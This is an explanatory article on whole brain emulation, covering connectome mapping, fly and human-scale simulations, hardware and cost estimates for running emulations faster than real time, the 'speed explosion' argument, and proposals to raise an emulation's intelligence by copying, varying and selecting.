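# Raising the intelligence of brain emulations: speeding up, enlarging and copying emulated minds

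## What a brain emulation is, and what it would mean to make one more intelligent

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to reproduce a particular brain's function in software, using a detailed scan of its structure and a model of how its cells behave. An emulation is the running program together with the mind it produces. No emulation of a human brain exists, but the idea has attracted a sizeable literature, partly because an emulated person would be software that its operators could copy, edit or run on faster machines. If human emulations ever exist, someone will want to make them more intelligent than the people they came from. Proposals include running them faster, altering them by trial and selection, and adding neurons and connections. How soon any of these could work depends on what an emulation contains and what "more intelligent" means.

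### From a brain to a running program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the distinction between simulation and emulation from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

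Researchers first record neurons firing in living brains, using implanted electrodes or fluorescent indicators under a microscope. Ideally, they also switch chosen cells on and off to see what each one affects. They then map the structure, which destroys the brain. They fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, the complete map of a brain's neurons and the synapses that join them.

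Modellers then write equations for the cells. A common simple choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage V obeys τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + RI. Incoming current I pushes the voltage up, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value V₀ at a rate set by τ, and the neuron fires and resets whenever V crosses a threshold. More detailed models split each cell into compartments and track each compartment's ion channels. These models all have unknown values, such as the strength of a given synapse, which modellers adjust until the simulated activity resembles the recordings. Finally, the program needs a body, usually a virtual one, to provide sensory input and carry out its movements.

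A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, including 69 billion in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, according to figures collected by Zanichelli and colleagues. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The most precise count, which covers only the neocortex, is 164 trillion, give or take 17 percent. Images of a whole brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives.

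### Why the wiring is not enough

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, since 1986, but there is still no convincing digital worm. Randi and colleagues (2023) found one reason when they activated the worm's neurons with light and watched the others respond. Zanichelli and colleagues recount that, across 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often took routes that the anatomy did not predict, because neurons also influence one another through molecules released outside the synapses. Electron microscope images show a cell's shape but very little about its receptors, ion channels or chemical messengers. Some of this may be recoverable from structure, since in slices of mouse cortex the size of a synapse predicts its strength. Nobody knows yet whether such inference would work across a whole brain. The question is important for humans because there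 is no way to record all the neurons in a human head.

A connectome also lacks the plasticity rules, which govern how synapses and wiring change with experience. It records only what those rules had produced by the time of death. If an emulation ran with every synapse frozen at its scanned strength, activity could still pass around the network, so the emulation might follow a sentence or work through a short argument using what the original person already knew. But it would remember none of this once the activity died away.

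The nearest human case to a mind without plasticity is Henry Molaison, who lost most of both hippocampi to surgery in 1953. He could hold a conversation but formed almost no new memories of events. He still improved at motor tasks with practice, which a mind with no plasticity could not do. Such a mind might be unable to think normally even for a few seconds, since short-lived changes in synapses may help to hold a thought in mind.

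For this reason Zanichelli and colleagues require full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections, even for a "minimal brain emulation". It is also among the least understood parts of the work. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025) budgets about $100 million for emulating an insect-sized brain, but lists the cost of growth and pruning as "highly uncertain - no guess". The total therefore leaves out an unknown part of the cost of a model that can learn. Improving an emulation by adding neurons would depend on modelling growth and pruning, because new neurons contribute nothing useful until learning has shaped their connections.

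### The state of the work in late 2026

The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons. The last column gives the largest share of an animal's neurons that anyone has recorded at once with single-cell resolution.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map at synapse resolution | Share recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, for about ten individuals | about 50% |
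| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | images of the whole brain, tracing unfinished | about 80% |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete, for one female brain and one male nervous system | about 1% |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 1–2% |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, mostly uncorrected | close to 0% |

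The zebrafish map was still under construction in September 2026, according to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*. The male fly's map was formally published that month. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced it for Google and its partners at the HHMI Janelia research campus. The map covers the brain and the nerve cord, and *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* (IlSoftware.it, 2026) puts it at more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. Within days, a developer used a simulation of the network to play the video game DOOM, but he had decided himself which cells would trigger which commands.

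Fly models have nonetheless improved. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female fly's connectome into a network of more than 127,000 integrate-and-fire neurons with one adjustable number, which scales the strength of every synapse. They set it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second brought a motor neuron of the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ, to about 80 percent of its maximum rate. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91 percent of the model's 164 predictions then agreed with experiment. That is a strong result for a single fitted number, and it suggests that the wiring determines much of what these circuits do. However, the tests covered only feeding and grooming, and the simulated neurons, unlike those of a living fly, stay silent until stimulated.

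In the most publicised result of 2026, the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual fly and claimed to have a complete emulation of a fruit fly brain (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* described the virtual fly's behaviours as "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" and put the accuracy of the earlier model, which had no body, at 95 percent.

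The technical account in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest. The virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom when simulated dust collects on it, then walks on and eats. Its brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The team chose by hand how firing in a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, should change the fly's speed and direction. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the steps. Visual input has little effect on behaviour so far, and learning is largely absent. Eon demonstrated that a model built from a connectome can start and steer ready-made movements at suitable moments. The model does not meet the criteria for a minimal emulation set out by Zanichelli and colleagues, one of whom, Shiu, is also on the Eon team, because it lacks sufficient plasticity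 and its neurons are not detailed enough.

Simulations of larger brains have more cells, but their wiring is based on less evidence. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. Its builders worked from databases of cell types and connections, since no connectome of a mouse exists. At Fudan University in China, Jianfeng Feng's group simulated 86 billion simple neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on some 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of real speed. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of Feng's own brain. The simulation is not an emulation of his brain, because the scan was far too coarse to show a single cell, as Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026).

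Forecasts of when a real brain emulation might arrive are educated guesses. The summary sheet *State of Brain Emulation 2025* predicts faithful models of brains with fewer than a million neurons within the decade, for low hundreds of millions of dollars, and identifies experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware. If that succeeds, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He acknowledges that the costs could be ten times higher and that the human emulation could arrive 20 to 50 years later than he expects. He also expects the first human emulations to be generic, assembled from many people's data, because no single brain will yield enough data. An emulation of a particular person, with that person's memories, would come later.

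### What intelligence means here

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and summarised it with a single statistical factor, general intelligence or *g*. Scores on different tests nearly all correlate positively, and *g* is the factor that best accounts for the overlap. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities vary together. Its square is the share of variation that a straight-line relation accounts for, so r = 0.3 corresponds to 9 percent. A correlation does not by itself establish that one quantity causes the other. The factor *g* describes differences among people, and nobody has located it in the brain as a component that an engineer could enhance.

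IQ tests estimate a person's standing on roughly this factor. Test makers give a test to a sample of the population, then scale the scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. On a normal curve, about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 44 scores above 130. An IQ is therefore a rank expressed in points, so someone with a score of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with 70.

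IQ scores are based on rank, and even the largest human population has a highest rank. A score of 160 is 4 SD above the average. On a normal curve, about one person in 32,000 scores that high, so a typical norming sample of a few thousand people will probably include nobody at that level. Only about one of the eight billion people alive would be expected to reach 195. An IQ of 300 would be more than 13 SD above the average, which corresponds to no rank in any possible human population, and we could not infer from it which problems such a mind could solve. A claim that a modified emulation would gain some number of SDs therefore has a fairly clear meaning within the human range. Beyond that range, the claim assumes that whatever produced the gain keeps working in the same way, and the only way to check would be to measure what the mind can do.

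### A faster mind, more minds, or a better mind

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways of exceeding human intellect. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster; his simplest example is an emulation on fast hardware. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He thought each could eventually bring about the other two, since many researchers, or fast ones, could work out how to build a better mind.

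An emulation's speed-up factor is the subjective time that passes for it divided by clock time, so an emulation with a factor of 10 experiences ten days in one day of clock time. Copying an emulation means running more instances of it on additional hardware. Amplification is any change that makes a single emulation better at reasoning and learning. Enlargement is amplification by adding neurons and synapses to the emulation's connectome.

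Speeding up, copying and amplifying an emulation are easy to confuse on an ordinary IQ test. An emulation sped up tenfold would do better on a timed test because it would have ten times as long to think, but its score would not change if the examiner used the emulation's own clock. A thousand copies would each score about the same as the original, though together they could get through far more work. Only amplification would let one mind solve, without help and in the same subjective time, problems it could not solve before. In practice the distinctions are less sharp, because extra time, colleagues and written notes help people with problems too large to hold in the head at once.

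To build a brain emulation, people need to know how individual neurons and synapses behave. Once the program works, they can run it faster or copy it without learning how its billions of cells together produce an argument or a plan. Amplification changes the emulated brain itself, and most changes to a working brain make it worse, so it may require more understanding of how the brain thinks.

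## Running an emulation faster than a human brain

Communication between chips may limit how much faster than a human brain an emulation can run. No single chip can hold a human brain, so an emulation would occupy thousands of chips, which would have to exchange signals and stay in step with one another thousands of times per simulated second. This could prevent the speed-ups of thousands or even millions of times that one might expect from signal speeds alone. The quickest nerve fibres carry impulses at around 100 metres per second, whereas light travels through optical fibre about two million times faster.

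### One step of simulated time

Computers usually advance a simulated brain in small time steps. A typical step is 0.1 milliseconds, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so one second of brain time takes 10,000 steps. Longer steps would need less computation but would be less accurate, because a spike lasts only about a millisecond and its timing affects which other cells fire.

At the start of a step, each chip updates the neurons in its own memory. For a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, it calculates the new voltage and checks it against the threshold. The Hodgkin–Huxley model requires more computation because it also tracks ion channels.

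The chips then deliver the spikes. A cortical neuron may have thousands of targets, many of them on other chips, so a single spike can require many messages. Each receiving chip looks up the affected synapses and adds their effects to the target neurons, whose data are scattered through its memory. Finally, the chips synchronise, because none can begin the next step until it has received every spike due to take effect in that step.

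*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at full scale. The group, which is separate from Jianfeng Feng's at Fudan, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program ran as roughly 295,000 parallel processes, each of which sent spikes to an average of about 19,000 others. A typical message was only 357 bytes long, but network links work efficiently with messages of several kilobytes, so the program bundled messages that were heading the same way. It also used the time that real signals take to cross the brain. The average message was not due for 76 steps, so it could travel while the chips did other work, but some messages were due after a single step and had to be delivered immediately.

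To run in real time, an emulation that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds must finish each step within 100 microseconds. To run s times faster, it must finish each step within 100/s microseconds. If updating the neurons takes c microseconds and the chips then wait d microseconds for messages, s can be at most 100/(c + d). Adding chips reduces c, because each chip has fewer neurons to update, but it does little to reduce d. On LineShine, a single hop between neighbouring nodes takes 1.07 microseconds. A program that had to wait for one such hop in every step could run at most about 93 times faster than real time, however many chips it used.

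### The hardware and the bill

Nobody knows how much computing a faithful emulation needs, because nobody knows how much biological detail it must include. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Zanichelli and colleagues instead calculated how much computing specific models need. The more detailed of their two reference models has Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each and synapses that strengthen or weaken briefly with use, but it leaves out long-term plasticity.

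In 2026 an online commentator, working with an AI model's help, estimated how many chips it would take to run this model, and at what price. The estimate is informal, but its main inputs come from data that Zanichelli and colleagues released with their report. Each synapse takes 8 operations per step, or 80,000 per second, which is 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for 170 trillion synapses. Each neuron takes 345 operations per step, which adds 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons. The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, of which synapses account for 98 percent.

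The estimate measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 can perform about 67 trillion operations per second of the kind used in a brain simulation. Its advertised speed is far higher, but that figure is for the dense matrix arithmetic used in AI systems, which is poorly suited to simulating a sparse network of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical capacity of the original 100,000 H100s in xAI's Colossus cluster at over 100 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which would be more than enough for the model. At 67 trillion operations per second per chip, however, Colossus would supply about half of what the model requires.

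Moving data in and out of memory is a bigger problem than arithmetic. If every synapse takes up 16 bytes and the program reads all of them 10,000 times per second, the chips must move 27 billion gigabytes per second, which would take about nine million H100s. Most of this traffic would be wasted, because cortical neurons fire only a few times per second, so a given synapse receives nothing in nearly every step. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one go how its state has decayed since the last spike. This takes around 100 operations per spike. The table shows how many H100-equivalents would be needed to meet each requirement at real-time speed.

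| Requirement | Updating every synapse at every step | Updating synapses only when spikes arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | about 5,000 |
| Memory to hold the synapses | 34,000 | about 40,000 |
| Moving data in and out of memory | about 9 million | 12,000 to 36,000 |

The entries in the right-hand column also account for long-term plasticity and assume that some numbers are stored at lower precision to save space. The bottom entry follows from the commentator's assumptions that neurons fire once per second on average, that each event moves 64 bytes, and that chips reach 10 to 30 percent of their peak rate when the data are scattered.

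Event-driven updating saves a lot of arithmetic but no memory, because idle synapses still have to be stored. Memory therefore determines how many chips an emulation needs. It also constrained the simulation on LineShine, where the whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes with about 2.7 petabytes of memory in total. The commentator estimates that an emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with 20,000 as the central figure. Only the upper end of that range is enough to store every synapse. The lower figures assume that an operator could delete the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has shown for a detailed brain model. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour.

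Several inputs are questionable, including the figure of 170 trillion synapses, which is barely above the count for the neocortex alone. The highest estimate for the whole brain would require about six times as much memory. The commentator is more cautious about event-driven updating than Zanichelli and colleagues, who expect it to reduce total computing by several orders of magnitude even if the neurons still need an update at every step. But those neuron updates alone take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the total could fall by at most a factor of about 47.

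The neuron updates also limit speed. If the emulation runs on 20,000 chips, each chip holds 4.3 million neurons and must perform about 1.5 billion operations per step. That takes 11 microseconds at the H100's lower-precision rate of 130 trillion operations per second. At five times real time, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves some time to deliver spikes. At ten times real time, a step lasts 10 microseconds, less than the neuron updates alone require. The commentator concluded that such an emulation could run at up to about five times real time.

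Even this looks optimistic given the estimate's own figures for memory traffic. Twenty thousand chips can move at most 60 million gigabytes per second, and perhaps 6 to 18 million when the data are scattered in memory. Simulating the synapses left after pruning in real time would require about 6 million gigabytes per second, which suggests the emulation could run at one to three times real time. Reaching five times would require the chips to sustain about half their peak rate, which might be possible if programmers found a very orderly way to arrange the synapses in memory.

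Within these limits, extra speed would be cheap. An operator who had bought 20,000 chips for their memory would leave much of their computing power idle by running the emulation in real time. Running it five times faster on the same chips would cut the cost of a subjective hour from $40,000 to $8,000. That is still forty times the roughly $200 an hour that a senior professional might charge.

### How fast existing simulations run

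No large brain simulation has come close to real time with a human number of neurons. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports the best measurements, which come from the Fudan simulation. The speed usually quoted for it, 1/120 of real time, is the slowest of three results. One second of brain time took 118.8 seconds when the neurons fired 30 times per second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes per second and 65 seconds at 7. The lowest firing rate is the closest to that of a real cortex, so 1/65 is the fairer figure. A straight line through the slowest and fastest runs suggests that the simulation would still take about 50 seconds if no neuron fired, so much of the running time went to work the machine had to do at every step regardless of activity.

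The Fudan group also used a much simpler model than the one in the cost estimate. It used integrate-and-fire neurons, its signals arrived without delay and its synapses did not change with learning. It had 47.8 trillion synapses, with an average of 1,000 inputs per cortical neuron, whereas a real neuron can have up to 10,000. Each time step lasted one millisecond. Lu and colleagues found that over one simulated second, this produced errors of around 5 percent in the neurons' voltages compared with steps a thousand times shorter, and that the errors tended to grow in longer runs. This may be acceptable for their aim of reproducing the slow signals of a brain scanner, but an emulation that had to follow a particular person's train of thought would probably need shorter steps.

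The Fudan machine's 14,012 graphics processors were older than H100s and each had a fifth of the memory, so newer hardware could exceed its speed. But the informal estimate implies that 20,000 H100s could run a harder model more than 300 times faster than the Fudan machine ran its own, and nobody has demonstrated anything like that.

The newest simulations are larger and more detailed, but their developers have paid less attention to speed. Feng and colleagues report that the main part of their runs took about 2,900 seconds, but not how much brain time this covered, so their results don't give a speed-up factor. Their model has twice as many synapses as the Fudan one, and again none of them changes through learning. The 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex on Fugaku gives an idea of how much computing power biological detail requires. It used 145,728 nodes for some nine million neurons, or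 about 60 neurons per node, while each LineShine node handled 4.7 million much simpler neurons.

Computers can already simulate small brain circuits faster than the tissue itself runs. The standard test is a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, with around 80,000 integrate-and-fire neurons. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a system, neuroAIx, that ran this circuit 20 times faster than real time. At that speed, 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time takes 5 microseconds to compute. But a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as the test circuit, and signals in its emulation would have to travel much further between chips.

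### Whether money can buy speed

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumed that the cost of running an emulation would be roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range of speeds. He reasoned that because the brain's billions of neurons work in parallel, an operator can divide them among more processors and finish each step sooner. An hour of subjective time would then cost about the same at any speed in that range, so the owner could choose whichever speed suits the job. Hanson's typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a human.

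The measurements on LineShine support him over a modest range. When Feng and colleagues quadrupled the number of nodes running the whole-brain model, from 4,608 to 18,432, it ran about 3.8 times faster. A model half the size ran 3.7 times faster when they went from 2,304 to 9,216 nodes, but doubling the nodes again made it only about 50 percent faster, because the chips had too little computing to do while they waited for messages. The full model's gains would presumably shrink in the same way at around 37,000 nodes, which is more than LineShine has.

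In an online exchange about Hanson's scenario, one participant argued that early emulations would each run on many processors, so adding more would speed them up almost in proportion. A critic replied that moving data would limit the speed long before arithmetic did. If N machines run an emulation N times faster, and each needs to know about activity everywhere in the brain, then each machine needs N times as much data per second and the network must carry N² times as much in total. A network that could carry ten times the traffic of a single machine at real time would be full when the emulation ran just over three times faster.

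The critic had made up these numbers to illustrate the principle, but realistic ones are no more favorable. It takes about five bytes to identify one neuron among 86 billion. If each neuron fires once per second, a machine that received every spike would take in 430 gigabytes per second when running in real time, roughly twice what a LineShine node's network connections can carry. Simulations of this size therefore have to send each spike only to the machines that contain its targets. Feng and colleagues found that their targeted scheme, which also sent messages during computation, improved performance by 59 to 262 percent over standard methods in which every process received every spike.

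The first participant replied, reasonably, that the brain itself sends signals slowly and through space. An emulation could divide the brain into small cubes, give each cube its own processor and connect each processor only to its six neighbours. Signals to distant regions would pass from cube to cube. The critic agreed that this would ease the problem but noted that a cube's surface shrinks more slowly than its volume. If each cube has edges of length L and the emulation is sped up by a factor of s, the arithmetic per processor is proportional to sL³ and the traffic through the cube's faces is proportional to sL². Keeping the arithmetic constant means shrinking L in proportion to s^(−1/3), so traffic per processor grows as s^(1/3). A thousandfold speed-up would therefore require ten times as much traffic per processor, which would be expensive but not unreasonable.

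Delay is harder to overcome than bandwidth. At a factor of 1,000, a step of 0.1 milliseconds must finish in a tenth of a microsecond, the time light takes to travel 30 metres. A single hop on LineShine takes more than ten times as long. This would not matter for most messages, since the average one has 76 steps to arrive. But neurons that affect each other within a few steps would have to be simulated on the same chip or very close together. If engineers managed this, Hanson's assumption might hold quite well, in that a subjective hour would cost about as much as it does at real-time speed. On the informal estimate's figures, memory traffic alone would require 12 to 36 million H100-equivalents, at least 120 times as many as in the original Colossus, at a cost of $24 million to $72 million an hour of real time.

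Adding more of the same hardware would therefore not provide large speed-ups at a reasonable price. A simpler neuron model would help a great deal if it were sufficient. An integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, while the five-compartment neuron takes 3,450. The simpler neurons would cut the time each chip spends on updates from 11 microseconds to about 0.1, leaving memory traffic and communication as the only serious limits. If an emulation instead needed 500 compartments per neuron, and the number of operations rose in proportion, the same 20,000 chips would run it at about one-eleventh of real time.

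Special hardware could address the memory problem by storing synapses next to the circuits that use them. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of a nervous system, already work this way and process spikes as they occur. The largest system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, so it would take about 1,300 such systems to hold the 170 trillion synapses of a human brain. The researchers also warn that Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, whose state changes continuously, are difficult to run on an event-driven system.

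Waiting for better conventional chips would help less than you would expect from the history of computing, because memory and the connections between chips improve more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues cite growth every two years of about 3 times in peak arithmetic speed, 1.6 times in memory bandwidth and 1.4 times in the speed of connections between chips. If these rates continued for a decade, arithmetic would become more than 200 times faster, but the connections only about five times faster.

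Compression is the most speculative option. Feng and colleagues cut the memory needed in one test to 21.8 percent by regenerating each synapse from a random seed when needed instead of storing it. This works because their simulated synapses are random and never change. But an emulation's synapses hold a particular person's memories and skills, which no seed could reproduce. A more radical idea is to train a compact neural network to imitate the emulation. Joseph Carlsmith judged in a 2020 study that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, which is about 14,000 times less than the detailed model needs. But a network trained on the emulation's behaviour would be only a simulation of the person, and it might fail in situations its training did not cover.

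### The speed explosion

If fast emulations could design faster chips, they could then run on those chips and design the next generation sooner. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this the "speed explosion" and traces it to a 1985 article by the artificial intelligence researcher Ray Solomonoff. He also quotes a short version of the argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, which begins, "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Suppose machines with human-level minds take over chip design. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years of work take one year of clock time, and the doubling after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so speed would pass every finite limit within that time.

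Chalmers grants that physics would eventually stop the process, but thinks it could first take speed far beyond human levels in a relatively short time. He also notes that Yudkowsky later marked his own article obsolete and no longer endorsed its argument from hardware trends.

The argument fails well before speed reaches any ultimate physical limit if part of each cycle takes a fixed amount of clock time. An advanced chip spends months in the factory, and a new factory takes years to build. Engineers who think faster do not speed up etching, deposition or testing. Suppose that of the original two years, 18 months are thinking and six months are manufacturing and physical experiments. The first doubling still takes two years, but the second takes 15 months, the third takes 10.5, and later ones approach six months but never go below it. Ten doublings take eight years instead of just under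 four, and twenty take 13. Speed would eventually double about every six months, which would still be extraordinary, but it would never become infinite. Emulations might also find ways to shorten the physical work, but this would require new equipment, which someone would have to build and test at physical speed.

The argument also assumes that doubling the speed of chips doubles the speed of the minds running on them, which is doubtful for an emulation spread over thousands of chips. If its speed depended on the connections between chips, and these improved by a factor of 1.4 every two years, the first doubling would take about four years instead of two. The delay between chips would eventually stop shrinking, because signals cannot travel faster than light and the chips cannot all be in the same place. In the near term, a runaway increase in speed is unlikely because manufacturing takes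 a fixed time and connections improve slowly. Fast emulations would have their greatest effect in fields where most of the work is thinking, such as mathematics.

### More time to think

Chalmers, too, treats speed and intelligence as independent. Speed would still be valuable. At a speed-up factor of five, an emulated mathematician could do ten years' work in two, which could be decisive if she had a deadline measured in clock time. She might also finish projects that no human could because they take 200 years of continuous thought, provided she remained willing and able to learn for that long.

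Speeding up an emulation would not help her understand a proof that she could not grasp after a lifetime of trying. She would also spend more of her subjective time waiting. At five times human speed, a colleague's one-minute answer would take her five subjective minutes to hear. Her owner might often do better to use the extra hardware to run a second copy of her.

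## Improving an emulated brain without understanding it

The operator of an emulation could read and change every number in the program, down to the strength of a single synapse. But people could build an emulation without understanding how the mind works, and then they would not know which numbers to change to make it more intelligent. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, nevertheless assumes that emulated people could raise their own intelligence by modifying themselves.

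### Why a faithful copy is hard to improve

Chalmers calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because whoever trains a human-level system can then improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary reproduction is not, because getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Emulation is like reproduction, because better scans and neuron models only make the copy more faithful, and a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original.

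Chalmers thinks emulation could still lead to greater intelligence, but only with another method to supplement it. He allows that people might modify emulated brains to make them more intelligent, or learn enough from them to build something better. He also thinks artificial evolution, in which programmers vary a population of systems and select the best, is probably an extendible method. His objection to emulation alone therefore leaves open what emulation and selection could do together.

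Robin Hanson has long argued that modification would be difficult. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he compared emulation to porting software to a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program as long as she knows the language it is written in. In a brain, that language is the behaviour of neurons and synapses. Hanson added that evolution itself mostly left old brain systems alone and wrapped new ones around them. A summary of *The Age of Em* also assumes that nobody could usefully reorganise emulations "beyond a limited set of tweaks".

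Hanson (2016) made a more detailed comparison in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing list exchange. Suppose you had dozens of tangled financial programs from decades ago, but only as object code (the instructions the machine executes), without the source code that programmers can read. You would struggle to extract a generic financial program from them. Hanson was discussing how to make a generic human mind rather than a more intelligent one, but both tasks require knowing which parts do what.

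Rafal Smigrodzki replied that brains are modular and organise themselves from a fairly small number of principles. He pointed out that brain-machine interfaces can move a limb with a few hundred electrodes and some software, bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord. Hanson answered that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than ordinary software, or whether a few principles would work without much more detail. The limb example is weak evidence, since decoding an intended movement is much easier than finding out how someone reasons. Smigrodzki's point about self-organisation is stronger, because a brain's plasticity rules take far less space to write down than its connectome, and an engineer could change how an emulation learns without editing individual synapses.

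### Copy, vary, test and select

Hanson's comparison is about people who try to improve a program by reading it. A method proposed in an online essay on superintelligence through brain emulation requires no reading. The operator copies an emulation, alters each copy slightly, tests them all, keeps the best and repeats. Evolution, which involves no understanding, produced human brains in roughly this way.

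An operator can easily copy a running emulation by saving its state and starting, say, 100 instances from it. They all begin with the same memories, education and mood, so any consistent difference in their later performance comes from the alterations made to them. Experimenters cannot match human subjects this closely, even with identical twins.

The operator must then decide what to vary, and a practical search would have to vary a small number of settings that each affect many cells. Random changes to individual synapses would be almost useless, because the search would gather so little information about each one. Picking one winner out of 100 provides at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information, so 20 rounds provide at most about 133 bits. That might be enough to roughly adjust a few dozen settings, but an emulation has 170 trillion synapses or more. Using every variant's score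 instead of only the winner's would provide more information, but still far too little.

An operator could try making the neurons more excitable by lowering the voltage at which they fire. They would then respond to weaker inputs, which might make thinking quicker or more associative, but lowering the voltage too far would cause the equivalent of an epileptic seizure. The operator could also try raising the learning rates, which determine how much a synapse changes after each event. An emulation with higher rates might master a new subject sooner but overwrite what it already knew.

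The operator could also vary the levels of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin and norepinephrine that alter how neurons respond. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More*, stresses how much they control. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit, without changing the wiring. In *C. elegans*, they act on every neuron and synapse. Adjusting them could therefore have large effects, but only if the emulation modelled neuromodulation. Neither of the simple neuron models used for flies and human-scale simulations would suffice.

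After testing, the operator keeps the variant with the highest score and uses it as the parent of the next generation. The expected gain depends on three quantities. Suppose the alterations change ability by m IQ points on average, with a standard deviation of s, and the test correlates with true ability at r. If everything follows a normal curve, the top scorer of 100 will on average differ from its parent by

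gain = m + 2.5 × r × s.

Most changes do harm, so m is negative. With m = −5, s = 3 and r = 0.8, the winner is on average one point better than its parent, and 20 such generations would add 20 points. With a poorer test (r = 0.6), the winner is on average half a point worse. These values are illustrative, since nobody knows m or s for any change to a human brain. But they show that a search can fail even when some variants are better than their parent, because the operator cannot reliably tell which ones.

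### Whether brains tolerate change, and whether that helps

Hanson expects random changes to a brain to be harmful because brains are fragile. The essay's author disagreed, arguing that people can function after losing an entire hemisphere and that electrical stimulation can improve performance in narrow domains. He reported that Hanson, in conversation, was not very confident that a search through such changes would fail, but doubted that it would dramatically affect a society of emulations.

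Surgeons remove or disconnect a hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, mostly in children. Many of the patients go on to walk, talk and attend school, but their recovery depends on years of adjustment in a young brain, and it is incomplete. They usually lose half of their field of vision and fine control of one hand.

Stimulation is weaker support than it sounds, because the essay claimed gains only in narrow domains. A current that helps someone with one task may not improve their general reasoning, and may even make them worse at something else. A search for general intelligence would need to find changes that help with many kinds of task at once.

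Drugs already let people adjust some of the same variables. Stimulants raise dopamine and norepinephrine throughout the brain, and in healthy people they have at most small effects on test performance. An emulation's operator could be far more selective, for instance by changing dopamine in only one region, so the drug results don't rule out larger gains, but they give no reason to expect them either.

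According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, but small molecular changes affect how they learn and feel. For example, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and antidepressants that act on serotonin alter emotional processing. If this is right, the plasticity rules are the most promising thing to vary but also the easiest to get wrong, and mistakes might take weeks to show.

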